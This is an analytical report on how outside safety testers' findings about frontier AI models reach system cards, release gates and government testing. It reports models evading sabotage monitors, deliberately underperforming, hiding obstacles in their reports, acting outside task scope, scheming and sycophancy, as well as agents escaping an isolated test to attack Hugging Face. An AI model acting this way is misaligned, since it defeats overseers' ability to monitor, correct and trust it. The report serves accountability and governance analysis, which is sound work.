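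GPT-5.5 is a less reassuring case because UK AISI could not confirm that OpenAI's response to its finding had worked. The institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak of the model's cyber safeguards, according to The Decoder. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that a configuration problem prevented the institute from verifying the final version.

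Short testing periods make this more likely. The work on biological misuse ran for months and was not tied to a single launch, whereas UK AISI had only three working days with Claude Opus 4.6. If a tester finds a serious flaw on the third day, the developer has to reproduce it, choose a fix and build a new version before anyone can retest. Unless the people who approve the company's releases agree to wait, the retest will happen after launch or not at all.

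Fixes made after release are still worthwhile when the developer hosts the model. CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent but did its red teaming on the released product, and users got the fix without installing anything.

### Turning a finding into a repeatable test

Human red teaming is slow and expensive, so developers try to reuse its findings. OpenAI's work on DALL-E 3 in 2023 is an early example. A language model rewrote each user's request before passing it to the image generator. To test this step, GPT-4 expanded the red teamers' prompts into a larger set, and a GPT-4 classifier checked whether the language model had refused each forbidden request or rewritten it enough to make it acceptable.

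This let OpenAI run the test again whenever it changed the system. But the classifier checked the text of the request before any image existed. On its own, such a test could miss harmless-sounding requests that produced harmful images, which was the problem with visual synonyms. Turning a finding into an automated test can therefore lose part of what made the finding important.

Findings can also lead to tests of something the red team never tried. Testers noticed that GPT-4 could encode and decode text, and OpenAI then studied whether one model could encrypt or compress a message for another model to read.

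OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes regression tests, which check that GPT-6 Astra's safeguards cover all the jailbreaks found in previous testing periods. The company also has a team on call day and night to deal with new ones. On OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Classifiers and monitoring might have stopped some of the requests that Astra did not refuse.

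A model's high score on old attacks is weaker evidence that it will resist new ones if the developer has trained it to resist those old attacks. To reduce this problem, OpenAI also ran new rounds of automated red teaming with its latest attacker models. This is sensible, but automated attackers can miss the same failures as the people who build them, and somebody still has to look for kinds of failure that are not yet in any test set.

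Once a finding has become an automated test, the developer can run it on every later model without inviting the tester back. The developer also chooses the pass mark and can retire the test. Ahmad and colleagues wrote in a 2024 paper for OpenAI that red teaming needs thresholds set outside the company and ways to hold someone accountable for the risks it uncovers. OpenAI itself decided that its safeguards for Astra were good enough.

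## How findings reach system cards and other public documents

Readers who want to know what outside testers found in a new model usually start with its system card, a document the developer writes and publishes with the model to describe its abilities, tests, risks and safeguards. The developer decides which outside tests to mention, how much space to give each one, and whether to put an unfavorable result in the overview or deep in the document.

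In their 2026 paper on auditing, Brundage and colleagues complain that public information about AI models rarely includes the exact test conditions. Readers can rarely judge from it whether a result holds under other conditions, or whether somebody softened or withheld bad news. The paper calls for audit reports with a standard structure that covers scope, level of assurance, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations. Reports would also list the assumptions behind each finding, and the finding would lapse when those no longer hold, which can happen within days because developers keep changing their systems.

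### What a reader needs to judge a result

The biosecurity organisation SecureBio tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra before the model's release on November 17, 2026, and published its own account, *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), two weeks later. The report contains most of what a reader needs, so the table shows a checklist filled in from it.

| Item | Why it matters | SecureBio's report |
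|---|---|---|
| Tester | Expertise and ties to the developer affect how far to trust a result | SecureBio, under its own name |
| Snapshot | The tested version may differ from the released one | One underlying model with several sets of safeguards, including launch candidates |
| Access | A failure with the filters off is different from a failure in the public product | Full safeguards; biological filters off; no biological safeguards at all |
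| Time | Testers in a hurry miss things | Access on October 26, preliminary findings on October 30, updated versions on November 6, final report on November 13 |
| Method | A failure rate means little without the tasks behind it | Biology benchmarks and a set of requests for help with evading screening; details in a longer technical report |
| Unfavourable findings | If there are none, readers can't tell whether the model did well or someone cut them | With the filters off, an early version rarely refused the screening requests |
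| Response | A fix that nobody has retested may not work | OpenAI supplied an updated version, which refused every request on that test |

The access row changes the meaning of the unfavourable finding. Versions with full safeguards always refused the screening requests, so the weakness was in a backup layer. An attacker who got past the filters would have reached a model that rarely refused. Reporting only that "GPT-6.2 Astra rarely refused" would make readers think the public product was unprotected, but if they were told only that the production version always refused, they would not learn about the weak backup layer.

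The dates also show that SecureBio had 15 weekdays from first access to final report, five fewer than the EU code's benchmark. It got the updated versions a week before it finished, so it could check OpenAI's fix. The retest found no problems, but it covered only one set of requests. UK AISI had no chance to check the final safeguards of GPT-5.5.

### Two OpenAI system cards

OpenAI published its system card for GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. Its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which covers GPT-6.2 Astra and the related model GPT-6.2 Sol, followed on November 17. The two cards differ most in where they report unfavorable findings.

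In the overview of the September card, OpenAI presents GPT-6 Astra as better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol and much more resistant to jailbreaks. But according to Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*, the card shows a few sections later that Astra writes shorter, more compressed reasoning than Sol, which gives monitors less to work with. In adversarial tests, Astra could deliberately underperform in ways that escaped even monitors built to catch that behaviour. Futurum Group also reports that UK AISI found Astra would still pursue actions outside the scope of its task.

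The November overview puts several setbacks near the top. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), quotes OpenAI's statements that both models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work, and that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing it was in a test. OpenAI also had to adjust when the two models refuse high-risk requests, because they had become less resistant to jailbreaks. Mowshowitz, often a harsh critic of OpenAI, credits the company for reporting this plainly. Someone who reads only the overviews would get a more balanced view of the November models than of the September one.

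The September card gives more detail about some outside tests than others. OpenAI names UK AISI and Apollo Research in section headings, and for Gray Swan's tests it gives the number of attacks and the number of attempts per scenario. But in the overview, OpenAI cites "rigorous internal and external jailbreak testing" without naming the external testers, so a reader of that passage cannot look them up or ask how long they had.

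OpenAI also gives these outside evaluations less space. By the page numbers in its table of contents, the company's own tests of whether Astra can evade monitors take up about 12 pages. UK AISI's evaluation of how well people can monitor the model takes up about one, and Apollo's alignment evaluation takes up less than one. A page is enough to state a clear conclusion, but it leaves little room for the prompts, failed runs and grading rules that another researcher would need to check it.

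The November card has a change log, which perhaps the checklist should include too. A developer can correct an online document at any time, and without a log, a reader who returns months later can't easily see what has changed.

### Three routes to the public

A finding can reach readers in the developer's words, in a passage the tester has approved, or in the tester's own report. If OpenAI had been the only source for SecureBio's result, it could truthfully have written that an outside biosecurity organisation tested the model and that every production version refused, and left out the early failure. A right to approve that statement would have let SecureBio correct mistakes, but the statement contains none. SecureBio would also have needed the right to add the early failure to the card.

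A tester that publishes its own report can choose what to emphasise. This is better for readers, provided the developer can't remove the parts it dislikes. The terms of publication vary a great deal, even for the same tester.

For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, participating companies could redact or anonymise non-public information about themselves, and any of them could withdraw partway through for any reason. METR sent them a draft a week before publication to notify them, not to seek their approval, and made minor edits in response. The report mentions redactions only where METR judged them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. Several interesting details that supported its main claims were redacted without a note, so readers can't assume that an unmarked passage is complete.

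Apollo got more specific terms for its work inside OpenAI, which began with the agreements of November 2026. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions. It can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can tell readers so.

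The rule about employees could matter a lot because some facts about a company are known mainly to its staff. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired said publicly that the arrangements make it easy for the company to keep things hidden. They may have a grievance, but they had also worked closely with outside evaluators. Transluce, another of the four organisations, can't share any results about internal-only models with the public.

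### What Anthropic redacted in November 2026

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the clearest case of a tester publishing its conclusion without most of its evidence. METR studied how much Anthropic's AI models were speeding up the company's own research. That isn't red teaming of a particular model, but the publication problem is the same.

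Over about 11 weeks, Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training and computing power, and around 15 interviews with key staff. METR then gave Anthropic a full report of roughly 100 pages, as Mowshowitz recounts in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). Anthropic could redact anything non-public, but METR could disclose the redactions and whether its findings depended significantly on the missing material.

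The public version included METR's main conclusion that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times, and it attributed most of the speed-up to AI. But Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could only list the missing material in a table, and some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what they covered.

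Some conclusions are therefore easier to check than others. The public version includes an estimate, based on Anthropic's index of benchmark scores, that progress since October 2025 has been 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Readers can dispute both the number and the method. METR also saw no evidence of a bottleneck that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months, which matters more for what happens next. Outsiders have to take this conclusion largely on trust because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. METR says its view of them changed several times as it got more detailed information.

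Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check. But he argued that explaining exactly what drives the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risks METR is worried about.

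The roadmap argument is serious. If a training method doubled the pace of research, publishing it could well lead others to copy it. But secrecy also protects Anthropic's business, and KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* notes that the company was about to sell shares to the public. Readers can't tell how much each motive influenced any given redaction.

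*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) makes the opposing argument, that nobody can build a science of AI risk on evidence that only a few people have seen. It was published six weeks before METR's report. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity. Cotra thinks it is too early to talk of "verifying" companies' safety claims, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control, and companies don't make standardised claims that anyone could verify. If researchers still have to work out what counts as good evidence, a trusted expert's verdict is a poor substitute for the evidence itself.

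Brundage and colleagues suggest a compromise in which the public gets a redacted report while the full one goes to the company's board, its executives and in some cases regulators. This would let someone other than the author and the company check the conclusions, but it would not help outside researchers improve the methods.

Redactions don't always deprive readers of this much information. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and found five redactions. It judged that publishing the missing passages would have had drawbacks for Anthropic without telling the public much more about the risk, although it would have labelled one of the redactions differently. A reviewer who has seen both versions can tell readers how much the redactions matter.

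A reviewer can also find that the public and private versions leave different impressions. In August 2026, Anthropic told the public that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just under two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated that one leading indicator implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

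The public sentence was defensible, since 1.97 is less than two, but it left out how close the estimate was to two and how unsure Anthropic was about it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the mid-July models were low, but also thought the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold at the time. No one with only the public report could have made that second judgement with much confidence.

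### The document as the thing under test

*To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes an unusual red-team exercise at DEF CON 32 in August 2024, in which 495 hackers looked for faults in the documentation of OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI. To earn a cash bounty, a participant had to show that the public needed a clearer account of what the model was for, what it could do or what hazards it posed. A panel from OLMo's own safety programme ruled on the reports and on changes to the documentation.

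Under these rules, a participant must show that a model's documentation is wrong or incomplete, and one bad output is not enough. Suppose the documentation gives a 95% refusal rate for requests for dangerous drug doses. Getting one such dose is consistent with that rate. But if a participant sends 200 representative requests and the model refuses only 120, the measured rate is 60% and the documentation is wrong. If the documentation doesn't mention drug doses at all, the participant can argue that it should. The rules also encourage testers to sample carefully rather than look for one striking screenshot.

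The approach suits an open model particularly well because the institute can't repair copies of OLMo that people have already downloaded, but it can tell those people what to expect. Someone choosing a model for a pharmacy's website would gain more from an accurate refusal rate than from a list of jailbreaks.

This approach has two weaknesses. The panel members came from the programme whose work they were judging, so the developer still made the final decision on whether its own documentation was misleading. Correcting the documentation can also leave the model as dangerous as before. If a developer changes 95% to 60%, the figure becomes accurate, but the model still gives out the doses. Even so, if developers invited people to attack their system cards in this way, participants could legitimately report errors of emphasis like the one METR found in Anthropic's August report.

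### Whether publication gives testers leverage

A tester who can't block a release can still threaten to embarrass the company. Cases where this clearly changed a launch are hard to find, partly because outsiders can't tell a fix made to avoid a bad report from one the company wanted to make anyway.

SecureBio's private report of its finding led to a change before GPT-6.2 Astra launched, but SecureBio didn't publish the finding until December 2, 15 days after the launch. OpenAI may have moved faster because it expected a public report, though it also had good reasons of its own to fix the backup layer.

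In 2025 Anthropic showed METR redacted and unredacted drafts of a report on the risk of sabotage by its models, and revised the report after METR's comments. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) then came out separately. A company that knows its reviewer's verdict will be public has a reason to fix weak arguments first.

In May 2026 METR (2026) published its view that Anthropic's February report on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other things, METR objected to the sample size and framing of a staff survey, which it thought provided little evidence about the overall risk. Anthropic's next public report, in August, still understated the acceleration, in METR's judgement. But METR evidently kept its access after the criticism, since the 11-week assessment began that same month. Evaluators who fear that one harsh report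 will end a relationship can take some encouragement from this, though METR is better known than most and harder to drop quietly.

Refusing to endorse a model has a weaker record, since Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 without Apollo's assessment.

Publication can also help people who are affected by a release but have no say in it, such as network administrators, who can act on a published warning without the developer's agreement. UK AISI spent five months building a simulated company network that it expected no model released in 2026 to break into. GPT-6.2 Astra, tested without the guardrails against cyberattacks that its public version has, broke in on all 12 attempts, and a typical run cost $168. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that after UK AISI published this result, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre called it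 a significant step up and advised organisations to reassess their defences.

On November 27 Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic for the unredacted report of METR's November assessment. White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, replied by letter on December 4. She called METR's findings serious and said the committee was right to examine them, but refused to provide the redacted information, saying it was too sensitive. Byrne (2026) answered the same day that a reason not to publish information did not justify withholding it from a committee that would keep it confidential, and asked for a confidential copy by December 11.

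## Who approves a release inside the company and what outside advice counts for

People inside a company have usually decided what to do about the risks in its safety report before a parliamentary committee asks for it. They decide at a release gate, the point in the company's procedure where named people choose whether to deploy a model. At OpenAI the chief executive has the final say, and at Anthropic the chief executive shares it with one other member of staff. Outside testers supply evidence for both companies' decisions, but neither company gives them any authority to decide.

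### What the written procedures require

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* tracks three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Staff test each new frontier model for these abilities and write a report on the results. If the model has reached the "High" level, at which it would significantly increase an existing risk of severe harm, they write a second report on its safeguards. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel, reads the reports and can recommend deployment, ask for more evidence or call for stronger safeguards. The chief executive or an appointee then makes the final decision and may accept any remaining risk.

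The advisory group has less power than its place in this process suggests. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's chair and members, who serve one-year terms, and can make decisions without the group. OpenAI states that the group has no ability to "filibuster". The board of directors can reverse leadership's decisions afterwards.

Outside input is optional throughout. OpenAI promises to work with third parties if it judges that a deployment warrants outside testing and suitable testers are available. The advisory group may also ask independent experts for an opinion, which then forms one part of the evidence. OpenAI's commitment is weaker in the document that a state can enforce. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document for complying with laws in California and the EU, OpenAI says only that it "may" seek outside input. Not For Private Gain (2026), an advocacy group that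 opposed OpenAI's restructuring, points out that violating this framework can bring penalties under California law.

The April 2025 procedure is unlikely to last. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). One of its unreleased models had broken into Hugging Face, the model-hosting site, and GPT-6 Astra was at or near the "Critical" level for cyberattacks. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model got that far. The advisory group makes a recommendation on proposed changes and the chief executive then decides, so the person who approves releases can also change the rules for approving them, unless the board intervenes.

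Accounts also differ on who prepares the evidence. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

Anthropic organises its decisions around periodic reports more than individual launches. Under the July 8 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its experts draft a Risk Report every three to six months on all its public models and some internal ones. Colleagues criticise the draft, and Anthropic usually also asks trusted outsiders for comments. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, then judge whether the assessment is good enough and what it means for deployment. After that, the report goes to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic.

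A company can defend a risky release by arguing that rivals' models already pose much the same danger. If this "marginal risk" argument plays a major role in Anthropic's decision to go ahead, the board and the Trust must both approve the report. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* treats this as an additional commitment for special cases. OpenAI can also relax its safeguards because of a rival's release. It must announce the change, keep its protections stronger than the rival's and conclude that overall risk would not rise meaningfully, but it does not need the board's approval. Anthropic's rule adds a check where self-interest is most likely to distort judgement. But the rule applies only if someone acknowledges that the argument played a major role, and the people best placed to do so are the two executives who want to proceed.

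Anthropic requires a full outside review only when the Risk Report covers a model that has crossed the company's threshold for automated AI research and the public version omits so much that readers can't judge the risk for themselves. METR thought Anthropic's mid-2026 models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold of this kind, so the requirement could soon apply.

The timing limits what such a review can achieve. Anthropic sends the reviewer the report within a week of sending it to the board and the Trust, and asks for public comments within 30 days, so an objection could appear 37 days after the board receives a report that executives have already approved. Anthropic says it will try to complete outside reviews before the board and the Trust look at a report, and may later require this.

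Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI describe their procedures in less detail. Of the three, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets the clearest approval requirement. When a model reaches one of its critical capability levels, the company can't make the model generally available until an internal governance body has accepted the written case that it is safe. Meta leaves approval to a leadership team. xAI assigns risks to internal "risk owners" and is less clear about who approves a launch. The table applies the scale of authority from informal influence to withdrawal power. Its last three rows use documents from 2025, which the companies can revise at any time.

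| Company | Who prepares the evidence | Who recommends | Who decides | Who can overrule | Position of outside testers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety staff | Safety Advisory Group (advisory role) | Chief executive or a person they name | Board, which can reverse a decision; its safety committee, which can halt a release | Advisory role; optional |
| Anthropic | Internal experts | Internal reviewers (advisory role) | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Board and Trust, through an approval requirement for marginal-risk cases | Advisory role; a review is required in one situation |
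| Google DeepMind | Safety and model teams | No separate body named | Internal governance bodies (approval requirement at critical levels) | No separate body named | Advisory role; optional |
| Meta | Research and product teams | Reviewers from several disciplines (advisory role) | A leadership team | No separate body named | Advisory role; optional |
| xAI | Staff and risk owners | No separate body named | Company management | No separate body named | Advisory role; optional |

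The last column hardly varies, and the companies intend it that way. The Frontier Model Forum, their industry body, holds that outside assessments can complement internal safety processes and corporate governance but don't replace them. A reasonable argument for this is that the company's staff know the model best and the company is answerable for the harm it does. But the same staff work for a business that earns nothing from a model it holds back. A board with some distance from that business could correct for that incentive.

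### Boards and trusts with some independence

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has the most formal power of these bodies. Its powers appear in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI signed so that the state would not object to its restructuring. The committee is part of the board of OpenAI's nonprofit, which controls the company. It can require mitigations, including halting a release, even when a model is within the company's own risk thresholds. On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not stockholders' financial interests.

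OpenAI also agreed to give the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. That wording suggests that a launch needs the committee's approval, but under the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI wrote before the restructuring, the chief executive decides and the board steps in where necessary. If the approval right works the same way, the committee has a veto, and a launch goes ahead if its members do nothing. The contract between the nonprofit and the company should settle whether the committee has to approve a launch. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to disclose the relevant wording, because outsiders don't know which decisions count as matters of "safety and security".

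The committee has used its power. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, testified in the *Musk v. Altman* trial that it had "sort of formally requested a delay of models" on two occasions. He said its requests for information or data had delayed models on many others, and that the company had not pushed back. Not For Private Gain, which quotes the testimony, found it encouraging but noted that nobody outside knows when or why the committee acted. Two formal requests without names or dates are little evidence of what the committee would do if the company resisted.

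Its independence is more limited than its powers. Kolter sits only on the nonprofit's board, as the agreement requires, and may attend the company's board meetings as an observer. As of September 2026, every other director of the nonprofit was also a director of the company. The agreement called for a second nonprofit-only director within a year of the restructuring, and Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) includes the same condition. Ten months after the restructuring, OpenAI had not named one. It had added two directors to both boards, each of whom runs a company that is a prominent OpenAI customer.

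The committee's members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. When the restructuring went through, KPBS (2025) quoted Robert Bartlett, a Stanford law professor, who expected the committee to have a "pretty active role". Such a role is hard for part-time directors who depend on the company for most of what they know about a model.

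Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has less direct power over a release, since its main power is to elect members of the company's board. Anthropic designed it to choose a majority of the board over time. The trustees select their own successors, but a large enough majority of stockholders can change the Trust's rules, and so limit its power, without the trustees' consent.

In April 2026, Anthropic gave the Trust the power to request an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the choice of reviewers, according to its change log (Anthropic, 2026). The second power may prove more useful, because a developer that picks its own reviewer can pick a lenient one. But the Trust can't stop an ordinary release under the policy. It can withhold approval only in a marginal-risk case, and there is no public record that it has ever done so. It could also help to replace the directors who supervise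 the chief executive, but that is too slow and drastic a remedy for a disagreement about a launch date.

Microsoft and OpenAI once shared a third kind of body, the joint Deployment Safety Board, which had to approve models above a certain capability level before either company deployed them. People from both companies sat on it, so each could in principle check the other, though neither had much reason to represent anyone else's interests. In late 2022, Microsoft tested GPT-4 in Bing with some users in India before the board had approved it. When The New York Times reported this in 2024, Microsoft first disputed the account and then confirmed it. An approval requirement only works if the company has to show someone the approval before it can deploy the model.

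### Four release decisions

In 2025 Apollo Research advised Anthropic not to deploy an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4, either to the public or inside the company, because of how often it schemed and deceived in tests where Apollo told it to pursue a goal at all costs. No outside tester is known to have advised more plainly against a deployment.

Anthropic made the decision. It published Apollo's advice in the model's system card. It attributed most of the behaviour to the snapshot deferring too readily to harmful instructions from whoever had set it up, a fault it was already working on. Anthropic trained later versions to correct this and released Opus 4 in May 2025. It relied on its own tests of the final model and did not ask Apollo for another formal assessment.

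Anthropic released a different version from the one Apollo had warned about, so it didn't exactly reject the advice. Its explanation may also be right. But Apollo never got to say whether the fix had worked, and readers had only Anthropic's account. A right to retest the final version would have solved this without giving Apollo any power to stop the launch.

Before OpenAI launched its GPT-4o update in April 2025, some of its internal experts said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. According to OpenAI's account, these experts spend time with each new model before launch. However, the automated tests looked good and the small share of users who tried the new version seemed to like it, and OpenAI chose to launch it.

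The update was sycophantic: it flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged rash decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days after the launch. The company later said that launching it was the wrong decision, and promised to treat problems of this kind as reasons to block a release, even if the evidence was a matter of judgement. Although the uneasy testers worked inside the company, it gave their concerns too little weight against favourable numbers. An outside tester with the same vague feeling, three days of access and no contact with the people who decide would probably have had no more influence.

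The warning about Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026, came mainly from Anthropic's own tests, which showed that the model was exceptionally good at discovering and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic decided against a general release and gave selected organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could find and repair weaknesses in important software first. No outsider is known to have required this. Anthropic could have sold the model widely, so this substantial restriction is evidence that a developer will sometimes hold back on its own initiative.

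It also left Anthropic to decide who would get a head start. A company in the programme could use the model to repair its software, while a small hospital with old equipment had to rely on its suppliers being included. The hospital had a strong interest in the terms of the release but no formal way to comment on them.

OpenAI made the most recent of the four decisions in September 2026, when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra about a month before the planned launch. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the company's own safety team identified the safety problems. The model sometimes continued a project without asking for permission, used outside tools when this was unsafe, and did not accurately tell users what it had done. It was also less "lazy" when a task became difficult, so OpenAI had to choose between a more persistent model and one that stayed within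 its instructions. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

Nobody has said publicly who made the decision. Under the framework, it would have been the chief executive or someone the chief executive had named. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, confirms that the company held the model back but describes the roles of the advisory group and the board's committee only in general terms. Either body may have pressed for the delay, or the safety team may have persuaded the chief executive on its own.

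UK AISI, an outside body, reported that the previous model, GPT-6 Astra, was more likely than two earlier OpenAI models to carry out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers in a simulation. The finding appeared in a system card, and OpenAI released the model anyway. An internal finding that GPT-6.1 Astra also failed to stay within the limits of a task did stop that model's launch. The two findings may not have been equally serious, since GPT-6.1 Astra showed more deception than its predecessor and UK AISI stressed that GPT-6 Astra's attacks were simulated.

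The formal thresholds would not have settled any of the four cases. Sycophancy and overstepping a user's instructions are not among the three abilities that OpenAI's framework tracks. Anthropic's policy of July 2026 has thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings and automated research, but none for cyberattacks, which were the reason for limiting Mythos Preview. Apollo's advice concerned a snapshot's behaviour under pressure, not a capability level. Each time, the companies used their general discretion, which let them act on dangers that no rule covered but left outside testers without a rule to cite.

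In these cases, advice had the most effect when the person giving it worked close to the decision and had clear evidence. OpenAI's safety team had both with GPT-6.1 Astra. The GPT-4o testers were close enough but had only an impression, and Apollo had strong evidence about a version that Anthropic was already replacing. Four cases are too few to establish a pattern, but they show that developers sometimes follow advice they could ignore, and that they may still not let the adviser check the result.

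### What the public record leaves out

All four cases are public because the company chose to describe them or confirmed a newspaper's report. Ray (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that OpenAI confirmed the story about GPT-6.1 Astra only after the Wall Street Journal had published it. The two delays that Kolter's committee requested became public through a lawsuit about a different matter.

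We therefore don't know how often outside testers advise against a release, or how often companies follow the advice. Suppose outsiders raised serious objections to ten models, and the developer delayed five and released the other five unchanged. If it disclosed only two of the delays, readers would think that it always followed outside advice. Undisclosed delays can also make a company seem less responsive than it is, because it may keep quiet about them to avoid embarrassment or hide its plans from competitors. Kolter's "many other times" suggests that undisclosed delays are more common than the public record implies.

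Companies also rarely disclose the standard they applied. Jain said GPT-6.1 Astra fell short in staying within its authorisation and in telling users about its work. Seven weeks later OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, and acknowledged that it was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. These omissions may have been much less serious than the problems that stopped GPT-6.1. Without a published measure, an outsider can't tell whether the later model met the same standard or OpenAI lowered it.

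Decisions about internal use are even harder to see. Not For Private Gain gives a chronology of the Hugging Face breach, in which about 700 of OpenAI's AI agents took part in an attack on the site from inside a test that should have kept them isolated. No release gate applied because OpenAI was not releasing anything. On June 27, 2026, OpenAI's staff linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that it did not need to be stopped. They resumed cyber evaluations on July 7, three days after the agents had crashed an internal server. The attack followed, and OpenAI disclosed its role on July 21.

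OpenAI said the Safety and Security Committee would oversee its investigation. It is not publicly known whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier warnings while it could still have asked for the test to stop. The 2025 agreement requires OpenAI to publish a yearly report on progress towards its mission. In September, Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to explain in the first report how it had kept the committee informed of such incidents, and when and how the committee had used its power to require mitigations or to delay or halt releases.

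## Government testing before release under voluntary agreements

Governments also test some frontier models before release. In the United States and Britain, they do this under voluntary agreements with developers. These agreements give the testers no formal power to stop a launch, but a government can still strongly influence one. In June 2026, OpenAI released a new model to only about 20 companies because the White House had asked it to limit the launch.

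### How a voluntary test works

The agency and the developer first agree on terms. When a new model is nearly ready, the developer gives the agency an early version, sometimes with reduced safeguards because testers learn little about how well a model can hack if it refuses to try. Some tests can be done in an unclassified setting, such as those on a simulated company network. Others need a classified setting, such as those that use secret knowledge of weaknesses in government systems.

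The agency then tells the developer what it found, and the developer decides what to do. This can work quickly, as it did in 2025 when CAISI, the US testing centre, reported flaws in ChatGPT Agent. But the agency can only advise, however serious the problem, so a developer that disputes a finding or doesn't want to wait for one can launch anyway.

CAISI announced its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, when it was still called the AI Safety Institute. In May 2026 it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. CAISI also said it had renegotiated the two older agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* describes the five companies as every major frontier lab in the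 US, although Meta is not among them.

By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, which shows that developers were willing to take part. The total doesn't indicate how often CAISI found something serious or how often a developer changed a model as a result.

CAISI had no permanent basis in law. Tom's Hardware reported in May that some members of Congress had drafted bills to give it one, but none had passed. An administration could therefore rename the centre, change its priorities or move its work elsewhere without asking Congress. Within six months, this administration had done or begun to do all three.

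UK AISI, set up in 2023, also depends on developers' consent, but its budget is about eight times CAISI's $10 million a year.

### The June order and the August framework

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that created a second route for testing. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave three agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework with AI developers: the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian systems.

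Under the order, the NSA's director decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified benchmark of their hacking abilities. A developer can ask whether a model it is still building will qualify. If so, it can give the government early access and work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" who get the model next.

| | CAISI agreements | Framework under the June order |
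|---|---|---|
| Who leads | The Commerce Department, through CAISI | The Treasury, the NSA and CISA, which consult Commerce |
| Main risks | Cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons | Cyberattacks |
| Which models | Those the developer agrees to provide | Those the NSA's director designates, if the developer takes part |
| Time | One week for Claude Opus 4.6 | Up to 30 days |
| Who sees the results | The developer, and until June 2026 often the public | Developers and researchers "as appropriate" |
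| Formal power to stop a release | None | None |

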